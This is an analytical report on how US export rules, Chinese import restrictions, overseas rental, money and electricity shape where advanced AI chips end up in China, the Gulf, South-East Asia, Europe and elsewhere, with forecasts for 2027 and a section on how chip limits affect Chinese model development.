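In October 2025, an eight-chip H200 server cost about 2 million yuan on China's unofficial market, and US law barred the chip's export to China. A year later, about ten Chinese companies had American licences, but the price had risen to more than 6 million yuan, or about $860,000, according to AsiaOne. The licences should have lowered the price if American rules had been the main reason it was high.

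Beijing's barrier may have helped raise the H200's price, but growing demand and scarcer smuggled supplies would have raised it even if Beijing had done nothing new. Other chips also became more expensive. The B300's price more than quadrupled between December 2025 and October 2026, although its legal status did not change. The price of servers with A100s, a chip Nvidia launched in 2020, had tripled to as much as $82,000 by June. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) links that rise to both the action against smugglers and a freeze at Chinese customs. The H200's price rose less than the B300's, as one would expect if the few chips that Beijing admitted slightly eased the pressure on prices.

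However, the price may have stayed high for a different reason than it rose. At the $27,000 a chip assumed earlier, a complete licensed H200 server would cost about $300,000, or $350,000 with the American tariff. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong were enough for 75,000 servers, and were more than twice as many chips as smugglers brought into China in 2025. If Beijing had let licensed companies bring those chips across the border, the largest buyers would have had little reason to pay smugglers an extra $500,000 a server. Smaller companies without licences would still have needed the unofficial market, but they would have faced much less competition from other buyers.

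At the end of October, Beijing's restrictions were probably keeping the H200's price far above the licensed price, although they caused only part of the year's price increase. American rules also contributed. 方 reports that buyers who couldn't find a B300 turned to the H200, H100 and A100, so the ban on the best chip raised demand for the H200. The price has been even harder to interpret since Nvidia stopped shipping licensed H200s in November.

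### Chips that never enter China

A Chinese company can avoid both customs barriers by leaving the chips abroad and using them over a network. Until the November 2026 rule, this was generally legal because the US government did not treat supplying computing power as an export. An Indonesian company could buy chips and rent them to a developer in Shanghai, as long as the developer was not on a sanctions list and did not use them for a forbidden purpose.

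The Shanghai start-up INF Tech, which develops AI for finance and health, did roughly that when it rented 32 racks of Nvidia GB200s from an Indonesian company, according to 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Larger Chinese companies rent more. The biggest item in ChinaTalk's estimate is a group of data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, where the American company Oracle works with ByteDance. Tencent and Alibaba have projects elsewhere in South-East Asia, and Chinese customers also rent in the United States and Europe.

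ChinaTalk's median for rented chips is about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, which makes rental the largest single source of Chinese computing power.

| Source of computing power | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range | Location of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports (ChinaTalk) | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | China |
| Chinese chipmakers (ChinaTalk) | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | China |
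| Smuggling (Epoch AI) | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | China |
| Overseas rental (ChinaTalk) | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Mostly South-East Asia |

The rental range deserves less confidence than the smuggling range, although it looks narrower. ChinaTalk guessed the size of each known project, added them up and multiplied the total to allow for projects it hadn't found. The multiplier serves the same purpose as Epoch AI's detection rate, but ChinaTalk had even less to base it on. It asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese customers, and none would say. ChinaTalk acknowledges that this part of its work is extremely uncertain.

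Delays in sending data between China and foreign data centres do not seem to rule out large-scale training on rented chips, although ChinaTalk argues that they probably do. The chips in a training cluster need fast connections to one another but only occasional contact with the developer. In March 2025, Chinese engineers took training data to Malaysia, built models there on Nvidia chips and planned to bring the finished models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Fortune (2025). Chinese limits on sending users' data abroad may be a greater obstacle, as one of ChinaTalk's readers suggested.

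In the Malaysian case, customs records would show Nvidia chips entering Malaysia and none entering China, but a Chinese company would own the finished model. Counting chips by location therefore overstates Malaysia's AI capability and understates China's. Neither the exporter-side nor the importer-side explanation can account for who gains the ability to build advanced models if it covers only physical imports.

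### What happened when Washington restricted rental

For years, the United States controlled the location of chips much more strictly than their use. This was mostly a choice, since the chips in Johor were already subject to US export law.

Companies began to react before BIS restricted rental in November 2026. On 9 November, Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026) reported that Nvidia's cloud partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. Three days later, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) described Chinese developers trying to rent as much chip capacity abroad as they could before Washington acted.

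The price of renting a B300 inside China rose by nearly 10% in about two weeks after BIS issued the rule, 方 reports. In the United States, it fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, quotes the head of Liquid Compute, who says Asian data centres are "trying to broker it into the US". One would expect this if the rule had forced Chinese customers out of foreign data centres and back into a market with too few chips. However, the evidence covers only a few weeks, and the US price may have started falling before the rule. Operators that already had Chinese customers also have until February 2027 to get a licence, so much of the effect may be still to come.

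Overseas rental had also weakened Beijing's control over which chips Chinese companies used. Customs officers could stop an H200 at the border, but ByteDance could use more powerful chips in Johor without importing anything. This probably made it easier for Beijing to turn H200s away, because its largest companies could rent chips abroad. Now that Washington is restricting rental, refusing H200s hurts those companies more, which may push Beijing to admit more of the chips if Nvidia resumes shipments. So far, the companies are preparing for Beijing to keep H200s out. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets towards Chinese chips, according to a Reuters report cited by 方, although those are scarce too.

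## Which other countries want the chips, and which can put them to use?

China is the only large importer known to have turned away AI chips that the United States had licensed. Most other governments able to host large numbers of them have been asking for more, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, which each have a state-backed AI company (G42 and Humain, respectively). The table shows where nine countries stood in early December 2026. The last column is the least certain, because few companies or governments publish counts.

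| Country | Permission to buy | Government's stance | Money and electricity | Chips installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | No licence for the government, G42 and listed American companies | Eager | Ample, but war has raised costs | Over 21,000 at Microsoft by late 2025; G42's total unpublished |
| Saudi Arabia | Licence needed; up to 35,000 chips approved for Humain | Eager | State money tighter; grid connections still to build | Unpublished; Nvidia and AMD systems delivered |
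| Malaysia | Licence needed, except for American companies | Eager; polices re-exports | Mostly foreign money; water short in Johor | No reliable count |
| Singapore | Same as Malaysia | Rations new data centres | Rich; little land or spare power | No reliable count |
| India | No licence | Eager; subsidises users | Large grid; modest public budget | About 38,000 in a state scheme by late 2025 |
| France | No licence | Eager | Surplus electricity; few large buyers | Part of the EU's 85,000 H100-equivalents in known clusters |
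| Ireland | No licence | Restricts new connections | Rich; grid strained around Dublin | No reliable count |
| Malawi | No licence | No known objection | Very little of either | Few, if any |
| United States | No foreign limit on finished chips | Federal government eager; many towns opposed | More money than anywhere; slow connections | Roughly 11–14 million H100-equivalents |

### The Emirates get their permission

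Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft obtained enough export licences under President Biden to install more than 21,000 Nvidia GPUs in the UAE, and that it uses them to serve models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments agreed on a far larger project, a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* puts the reported ceiling at 500,000 advanced chips a year for the whole country, with a fifth for G42. The Times of Israel cites an estimate by the analyst firm TrendForce that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips draws about 140 kilowatts, so the campus's first 200 megawatts could run roughly 100,000 chips. At that rate, the full 5 gigawatts could run about 2.5 million chips, which would take about five years to import at the reported ceiling.

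The licences were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), that is enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country, but well below the 100,000 chips a year that G42 had sought. Deliveries lagged behind the licences. The Emirati ambassador in Washington said G42 received its first batch in May 2026. By July it had received no more.

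Just Security blames disputes inside the US government for much of the delay. But a larger licence might not have helped much in those months, because the campus had no finished buildings to put the chips in. G42 could have used some in its older data centres.

On 10 July 2026 BIS removed most of the obstacle. Its new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), allows the UAE government, G42, G42's subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies and their subsidiaries in the country to receive AI chips without a licence. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) names Amazon, Apple and xAI among the eight. Any other buyer in the UAE still needs a licence.

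The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless the two become American companies or successfully reapply, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*. Hancock (2026) reports in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* that G42 has held preliminary talks about selling a majority stake to US companies.

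G42 had permission to import chips before it had the buildings to house them, but the first buildings are now nearly ready. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that G42's data centre company, Khazna, has completed the two buildings that will hold the first 200 megawatts and is preparing them for use. If G42 can fill them with chips before April, it will have done so without needing Washington's approval for each order. Nobody has published delivery figures since the July rule, so it is too early to say whether wider eligibility brought more chips.

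### Saudi Arabia has a licence and needs a budget

Humain received at least some of its Blackwell chips in December 2025. It also runs AMD's MI355X chips, which TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) describes as live and serving customers. In October 2026, it announced a plan with Nvidia to install around 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 megawatts of capacity, starting that quarter, with large deployments from mid-2027 (Hancock, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, 2026).

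That is fewer chips than the 35,000 the United States had already approved, and less than a twentieth of the 600,000 that Humain said in November 2025 it meant to buy. The licence may still have mattered, since a company that can count on only 35,000 chips has little reason to publish a detailed plan for more. But Humain would have had trouble paying for 600,000. At the American price of about $550,000 for a server with eight B300s, 600,000 chips would cost about $41 billion, compared with $2.4 billion for 35,000.

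Humain's known funding is closer to the smaller figure. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) describes contributions of 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) linked to the oil company Aramco's purchase of 49% of Humain, and a framework for up to $1.2 billion in state loans. Humain also hopes to raise a $2.5 billion fund. Together, these sums would buy about 90,000 chips and leave nothing for buildings. Partners may pay for more chips, since Elon Musk's xAI has announced a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain. But the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund has told its companies to rely less on the fund.

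The first loans show that Humain expects trouble getting electricity to its sites. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that up to $293 million will go towards GPUs for about 25 megawatts, while up to $373 million will pay for substations and power lines for as much as 1 gigawatt. Saudi Arabia has plenty of fuel, but the equipment it needs to deliver electricity to a particular site takes years to build. Official figures put the kingdom's data centre capacity at 467 megawatts in early 2026, seven times the 2021 level, and Humain alone is aiming for 3 gigawatts by 2030.

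For now, money and grid connections probably limit Humain at least as much as its licence does. If it found the money, the licence would soon become the tighter limit, because Saudi Arabia has no exemption like the UAE's.

### How capital and power buy a licence

The Gulf states can bargain for chips with their money and energy. The UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI-related projects, about two and a half times its annual economic output. The Commerce Department reportedly approved the November 2025 licences only after pressing the Emiratis to deliver on their pledges. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) announces the July exemption alongside a renewed Emirati commitment to "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in a statement carried by AI Spectrum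 India that the company will match in the United States whatever it builds at home.

Matching also partly answers the domestic objection that American developers need the same chips. If Emirati investors fund a data centre in Texas for each one in Abu Dhabi, selling chips to the UAE looks less like a loss of computing power. While chips are scarce, however, those investors can pay for the Texas data centre but can't create the extra chips to fill it.

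The UAE also gave up some freedom. It cut its AI ties with China in 2023, according to an International Institute for Strategic Studies report cited by DW. G42 put its licensed chips under a BIS-approved compliance system and accepted strict security and reporting conditions. G42's owners may now have to sell control of the company to keep its exemption.

Capital and energy aren't enough to secure an exemption. Saudi Arabia has both, and Humain received the same allocation as G42 in November 2025, yet only the UAE got the July exemption. The most obvious difference is military. BIS's reasons include the UAE's support for the American campaign against Iran that year, a long defence partnership, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment already in the United States. Just Security adds that the UAE's national security adviser had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company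 founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy. That doesn't show that the purchase influenced the decision. With so many possible reasons and only one case, nobody can separate the effect of the investment pledge from the effects of the others.

Mohammed Soliman, an analyst Hancock quotes, thinks Humain is looking for outside investors partly to prepare for an arrangement like G42's. If he is right, American shareholders would remedy both the company's shortage of money and its lack of an exemption.

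### What the Iran war did to Gulf capacity

In March 2026 Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues report in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that drones damaged three Amazon data centre sites in the UAE and Bahrain that month, and that satellite images from July showed damage to two in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces named the Abu Dhabi campus as a target in a video.

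The Emirati government responded by planning to replace the single campus with smaller sites around the country, some of them underground and surrounded by air defences, according to a Reuters report cited in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan or what it would cost. Khazna has since finished two buildings at the campus, so the change presumably affects the later phases.

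Besides cheap energy, the Gulf's main attraction for foreign developers had been speed. Just Security reports that a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months to connect in the UAE before the war, compared with two years in the United States. It then assumed a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and annual war insurance costing 0.5% of the investment. Those modest changes were enough to push the likely return below that of an American site.

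The Middle East Institute takes the opposite view, that Iran tried to frighten investors away and failed. It counts 8 to 10 gigawatts of planned AI capacity in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Plans are weak evidence that investors stayed, because governments are slow to cancel flagship projects and can keep a 2030 target without spending anything. Actual commitments since March are mixed. Amazon has promised up to 50 megawatts in Saudi Arabia by 2028, a real but small commitment, and an adviser to regional operators told Fattah and colleagues that some international investors were carrying on almost as before while others waited. Epoch AI warned in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but three months later the Emirati fund MGX raised $49 billion for AI deals.

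Staff may be harder to protect than buildings. A workforce report cited by Just Security found that only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists had studied there, compared with over half in Saudi Arabia and Singapore. If foreign specialists left, Microsoft could still run a data centre in Abu Dhabi with a small crew, but G42 would struggle to train leading models of its own.

Even without a war, the campus would strain the UAE's grid. At full size, it could use a quarter as much power as the whole country now does, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. The United States widened the UAE's eligibility in the same year that the war made capacity there more expensive, so any later change in Emirati imports will be hard to interpret.

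### Malaysia's boom depended on permission

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) puts data centre and cloud investment at 123.5 billion ringgit, or about $30 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. Foreign companies supplied most of the money, and some projects relied on Chinese customers.

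Malaysia's government has never tried to keep American chips out. In July 2025 it introduced a permit for US-origin AI chips leaving the country or passing through it, and exporters must give 30 days' notice. Companies don't need the permit to install chips in Johor. The rule seems intended to keep Washington willing to sell.

In November 2026 Malaysia's government went further. On the 12th, it said it was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of powerful chips (AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)). On the 18th, two days after BIS issued its licence rule for Malaysia and four other countries, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that by the 24th the government was preparing to warn operators about companies on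 American blacklists. The New York Times had reported that a company called Speedmatrix was running Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre.

Lenders reacted even faster. Teoh (2026), *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, published on 13 November, three days before the American rule, quotes banking executives who said that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres had stalled. The banks had held back largely because they feared that the chips might not come, or that Chinese tenants might not be able to use them, though the projects alone would have shown only a lack of money. Doubts about eligibility can therefore reduce a country's capacity to use chips, and in the Gulf, capacity can also help states gain eligibility.

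Malaysia can still receive large numbers of chips through exempt American companies such as Microsoft, but those companies will face other limits. Johor is short of the treated water that many data centres evaporate to cool their equipment. In late 2025 the state stopped approving the categories of data centre that it said used the most water.

### Countries that could buy freely

India has never needed American licences for ordinary purchases of AI chips. Its government wants the chips badly enough to subsidise them. By late 2025 its IndiaAI Mission had gathered about 38,000 GPUs from private operators and was offering them to researchers and start-ups for less than a dollar an hour. Even if all of them had been H100s, they would have fitted within the Diffusion Rule's abandoned quota of 49,901.

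The scheme stayed small because the mission's whole budget was only around $1.2 billion, which had to cover several years and much besides chips. By contrast, Google announced in October 2025 that it would spend $15 billion over five years on an AI centre in Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast, and Microsoft followed that December with $17.5 billion for the country. The Indian government encouraged more foreign investment in its February 2026 budget by offering foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell to customers worldwide from Indian data centres.

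A 1-gigawatt site would hold about half a million current chips, more than ten times the number in the government's scheme. Its power demand would equal only about 0.2% of India's generating capacity, so the difficulty is getting reliable power to one place rather than producing enough nationally. If the American projects open on schedule, India's stock of chips will rise sharply without any change in its eligibility.

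France has even more power to spare. In 2024 it exported 89 terawatt-hours more electricity than it imported, an average of about 10 gigawatts. At 2 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the cooling, that would run 5 million chips, about sixty times the EU's known total in July 2025, counting each chip as one H100. A developer couldn't use the whole surplus because it shrinks on cold winter evenings. France clearly has enough electricity and permission to import chips, but it lacks a company with Microsoft's budget and customers. The largest French projects have looked abroad for capital. Just Security notes that MGX has increased its investment in a campus near Paris for the French AI company Mistral, so Emirati money is helping to install chips in a country that needs no licence for them.

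Malawi also needs no licence, because it is in none of the three groups of countries where the United States enforces its requirement on buyers. Ten thousand H100s in complete servers would cost about $345 million, which is roughly 3% of Malawi's annual GDP and more than it spends on imports in a month. The country has also had a severe shortage of foreign currency, which it would need to buy the chips. They would draw perhaps 15 to 20 megawatts from a national power system with only about 500, in a country where about one person in six has electricity.

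A foreign company could bring its own money and generators, as Google is doing in India, but it would have little reason to choose Malawi over a country with better connections and more customers. Neither more export licences nor a friendlier import policy would change that. Malawian researchers could rent a modest amount of computing power in another country for far less than a data centre at home would cost.

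### Do governments refuse chips because they fear dependence?

Outside China, governments that worry about relying on the United States have mostly bought the chips anyway. The UAE's ambassador to Washington, Al Otaiba, said in May 2026 that his country was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging. Just Security still interprets MGX's French investments as a hedge that keeps some options open outside the American and Chinese industries. The hedge is mild because the French company Mistral also relies on Nvidia.

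A government could hedge more boldly by buying from Huawei. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but her ministry withdrew the statement almost immediately. By late 2026 Huawei had no chips to spare for foreign customers, so a government that refused American chips would have gone without, which few were willing to do.

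Importing states have resented American conditions more than they have refused them. Just Security describes growing Emirati frustration before the July exemption, but G42 had already accepted the security terms. The objections have affected who owns the data centres and which customers they serve, but they haven't blocked chip imports.

### Rationed electricity and local votes

Singapore has the money to fill many more data centres than it allows. It stopped approving new ones in 2019, when they used about 7% of its electricity, and resumed in 2022 under strict efficiency rules. In 2024 it set aside at least another 300 megawatts, enough for about 150,000 current chips if operators used all of it for AI. Singapore is short of land and clean power, but the government also chose to keep electricity for other uses. Much of the demand moved across the strait to Johor.

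Ireland faces the same choice. Data centres used 22% of its metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015, and the grid operator has in effect closed the Dublin area to new ones until about 2028. A regulation of December 2025 requires new data centres elsewhere to provide generators or batteries to match their demand. These restrictions are partly technical, because the Irish grid couldn't safely supply many more data centres. They also reflect a political decision about how much to build and who should pay for it, which no change in American export rules would affect.

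The United States is by far the largest importer and gets most of its chips from Taiwan. Its government wants the chips, and BIS's rule for the UAE requires that Emirati access not compromise the data centre build-out in the United States. Opposition comes from communities near the proposed data centres.

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution (Capital B, *Revolting Against Data Centers*, 2026).

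Those voters weren't rejecting foreign technology, and few were likely thinking about Taiwan. But their votes still leave a developer with chips and nowhere to put them, just as a grid operator's refusal would. So far developers can usually try another county, and the United States has more than 3,000. The votes will reduce how many chips the country can install only if they spread to most places with spare power and good connections, or if the delays push companies to build abroad.

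## Where does each explanation expect advanced AI capability to spread?

If American rules decide where AI chips go, changing those rules should affect where chips are installed within a year or two. If importing countries' acceptance and capacity decide it, the same change should make little difference. The table lists what each explanation implies for the end of 2027 and a result that would count against it. The thresholds are rough because nobody has published forecasts in this form.

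| Place | Explanation | Forecast for the end of 2027 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Exporter-side | About 10% of the world's AI compute or less, because the best chips stay barred | 15% or more while the controls and their enforcement hold |
| China | Importer-side | Small quotas of licensed chips, even if Nvidia resumes shipments | Buyers bring in most of what their licences allow |
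| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Exporter-side | Local companies add chips at less than half their 2026 rate, while American companies carry on | Local companies add chips as fast as before, though BIS approves few licences |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Importer-side | Growth follows power, water and finance, and new customers replace Chinese ones | Finished data centres with power and customers stand empty for want of licences |
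| Gulf states | Exporter-side | The UAE fills its new buildings, and Humain stops near its licensed 35,000 chips | Humain leaves much of its licence unused |
| Gulf states | Importer-side | Both countries install what their buildings and budgets allow, well below what Washington permits | Humain has money and power for far more than 35,000 chips but can't get a licence |
| Europe | Exporter-side | Faster growth than in countries whose buyers need licences | Saudi Arabia and Malaysia grow faster |
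| Europe | Importer-side | The EU stays below 5% of known cluster capacity | Its share doubles without quicker grid connections or larger buyers |
| Low-income countries | Exporter-side | Imports rise noticeably, since most of these countries need no licence | Imports stay near zero |
| Low-income countries | Importer-side | Hardly any large clusters, and people use models that run elsewhere | Several countries install 10,000 chips each without new power or foreign money |

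The five countries newly under licence provide the clearest test, because Washington changed their eligibility suddenly and for its own reasons. In Johor, American and Malaysian companies share a power grid and a water shortage, but only the Malaysian companies need licences. Suppose that from 2026 to 2027, the number of chips installed there each year rises from 100,000 to 120,000 for American companies but falls from 50,000 to 15,000 for Malaysian ones. If Malaysian companies' installations had also grown by a fifth, they would have reached 60,000, so the rule probably reduced them by about 45,000 chips. The loss for Malaysia as a whole would be smaller if Microsoft or Google used some of the power that Malaysian companies left unused.

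If the UAE led Saudi Arabia, that would be weak evidence for either explanation, because the UAE has both the exemption and the finished buildings. Humain's use of its licence would be more informative, and so would deliveries to G42 after April 2027, when its exemption is due to expire. If those deliveries stopped then while G42's buildings still had room, eligibility would clearly be what was limiting them.

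Defenders of the exporter-side explanation can reply that it doesn't cover Europe and low-income countries because it applies only where export rules restrict buyers. That is fair, but it leaves them without a forecast for most countries. Low imports in 2027 might also be partly due to Nvidia's order backlog.

### If Washington licensed the B200 for China

Only a licence for a better chip would fully test the forecasts for China, and that is unlikely before 2028. ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026) reports that in November 2026 President Trump said he would allow sales of Blackwell chips such as the B200 to China in two or three years, once Nvidia had something better. Kommersant's *Трамп* (2026) reports that he told reporters at the end of that month that China should not have them. The ban in the defence bill would last until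 at least mid-2028 if the bill became law in December.

Suppose the bill failed and BIS licensed a million B200s for 2027, or 100,000 for each of the ten or so companies with H200 licences. At about 2.3 H100-equivalents each, the chips would more than double the AI compute inside China at the end of 2025. Nvidia couldn't supply them all during a shortage, so suppose it offered 400,000. At around $40,000 each, those would cost $16 billion, about half of Alibaba's annual capital spending at its recent rate. They would need some 800 megawatts, which China could provide.

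If the exporter-side explanation is right, all 400,000 chips would enter China within about a year, because American rules had been keeping them out. Under the importer-side explanation, Beijing would ration them. If it approved 150,000, which is within the total it reportedly planned for the H200, imports would stop there, because that is the smallest number in the minimum model. A licence for another million chips would not increase imports.

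Sales of Nvidia's H200 to China have already provided a partial test of these explanations. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated in March that the January rule could permit exports of roughly 787,000 to one million H200s, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could manufacture that year. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million. Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* expected the sales to improve China's ability to develop leading models. But by late October, Nvidia had sold China at most about 120,000.

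The United States may have caused some of the early delay. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to speed up approvals, which suggests they were not already moving fast. But that pressure makes it hard to argue that Washington was quietly holding the chips back.

The number of B200s imported wouldn't be enough to settle the question. If 150,000 arrived, Beijing might have stopped the rest, or Nvidia might have sold them to American buyers. If Beijing had stopped them, smuggled B200s would still sell for far more than licensed ones, and finished chips would pile up in Hong Kong, which wouldn't happen if Nvidia had sold them elsewhere. An observer would also need to wait at least a year, since Beijing took about seven months to go from blocking H200s to admitting small numbers.

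Beijing would most likely admit many more B200s than H200s but keep its quotas, a result between the two forecasts. Other countries would get fewer chips while the shortage lasted. The Institute for Progress calculated that even making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s for American customers, because both chips use the same memory stacks.

### From chips to capability

A country can train a leading model, run a model for millions of people, or use one that somebody else trained. These activities need very different numbers of chips, as the Chinese model Kimi K3 illustrates. The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released it on 16 July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

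Training a model of this size takes a large cluster of fast, closely linked chips, plus many more hours of chip time for failed experiments. Few companies worldwide have enough chips to do this.

Shen (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within four days of releasing Kimi K3 because it was short of the computing power to run it. China's daily use of AI models reached about 500 trillion tokens in June 2026, nearly four times the level six months earlier, according to *KIMI之殇* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. That is roughly 350,000 tokens a day per person, although software agents probably account for much of it.

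Running K3 takes almost no chips by comparison. Moonshot scheduled the release of its weights for 27 July, so anyone with suitable hardware could download and run it. If each parameter takes half a byte, a common level of compression, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes. A server with eight Nvidia B300s has about 2.3 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold the model. A university or ministry in almost any country could afford such a server, which costs $550,000, though a single one couldn't handle a whole nation's requests.

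### How far do chips limit Chinese developers?

AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (July 2025) concluded that chip shortages had so far limited Chinese companies more in running models than in training them. It noted that DeepSeek had restricted access to its service after releasing its R1 model. It also mentioned reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be idle, which suggested that badly run data centres were part of the problem.

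By late 2026, limits on users were widespread. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) describes reports that DeepSeek imposed daily caps on non-paying users in November and cut off long conversations to save computing power. After Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, customers on its 199-yuan monthly plan complained of reaching their limits after a few complex tasks. One developer found that the old version of a more expensive plan had provided about 1.94 times as much use as the new one, though the test covered only 49 requests. Moonshot had meanwhile cut its price per token by about a third, so it was probably steering heavy users towards paying by the token. American cloud companies are also short of chips. Usage limits alone therefore can't measure the effect of export controls.

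The effect on training is harder to judge. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work done through typed computer commands. Huxiu calls this result very close to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) describes the earlier K3 as approaching the best American systems with comparatively little computing power.

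But K3 is poor evidence that a developer can do without advanced chips. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used more of them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He also accused it of distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, in this case those of Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Chen (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that the company was seeking more such chips for a much larger successor.

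K3 was also further behind on some tasks than on others. British and American government testers had it try to break into a simulated company network, a task with 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that K3 finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same results from those models.

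Chinese chips can take over part of the work. Besides DeepSeek's service on Huawei's Ascend 950, Z.AI, another Chinese developer, has a cluster of 100,000 domestic chips for running models. Huxiu's *没有英伟达，大模型也能跑？* (2026) reports that this hardware handles all the online traffic of one of Z.AI's smaller models. Training on Chinese chips is less efficient. In the later stages of training a trillion-parameter model, Huawei's Ascend 910C achieves only 30–35% of its rated speed, compared with 40–50% for an H100. At the midpoints of those ranges, 100,000 910Cs would do the work of about 56,000 H100s, although their combined rated speed equals that of about 78,000.

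The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If release speed depended only on chips, a doubling of the gap would mean that about half of Moonshot's development work ran abroad. Rented chips supply only about a third of Chinese computing power overall, so Moonshot seems unusually exposed to losing overseas access.

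A longer gap between Moonshot's releases would leave its users with older models. Suppose each new Moonshot model matches the best American model of seven months earlier. With releases six months apart, Moonshot's latest model is three months old on average, so it trails by an average of ten months. With releases a year apart, the average lag is 13 months. Users would face a noticeable delay but would still have access to advanced AI.

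The forecast assumes a complete cut-off, whereas the November 2026 rule still allows some rentals. Factors other than chips also cause delays. Z.AI had planned to release its three-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5 in November 2026, but stronger American safeguards against distillation helped delay it. One person familiar with the matter said the new rule could push the launch into 2027. In the meantime, Z.AI released a model a quarter of that size, which it says performs as well as models of two to three trillion parameters.

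These cases support the exporter-side explanation for training, although restricting chips seems to slow leading Chinese developers by months and has not stopped them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September that tighter controls on chips, chipmaking tools, smuggling, overseas rental and distillation together could widen the American lead significantly in three to five years. His company competes with the Chinese developers, and his forecast extends well beyond 2027.

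### Capability without chips

A country with few chips can still acquire a good deal of AI capability by downloading models or paying for access. Moonshot charges 68 yuan, or just under $10, for a million tokens of output from K3.1 Pro. An office in Malawi could buy several long books' worth of text for that price, using chips in another country. The office would need an internet connection, a way to pay and staff who knew what to ask for, so of the factors the importer-side explanation emphasizes, skills matter more here than power supplies.

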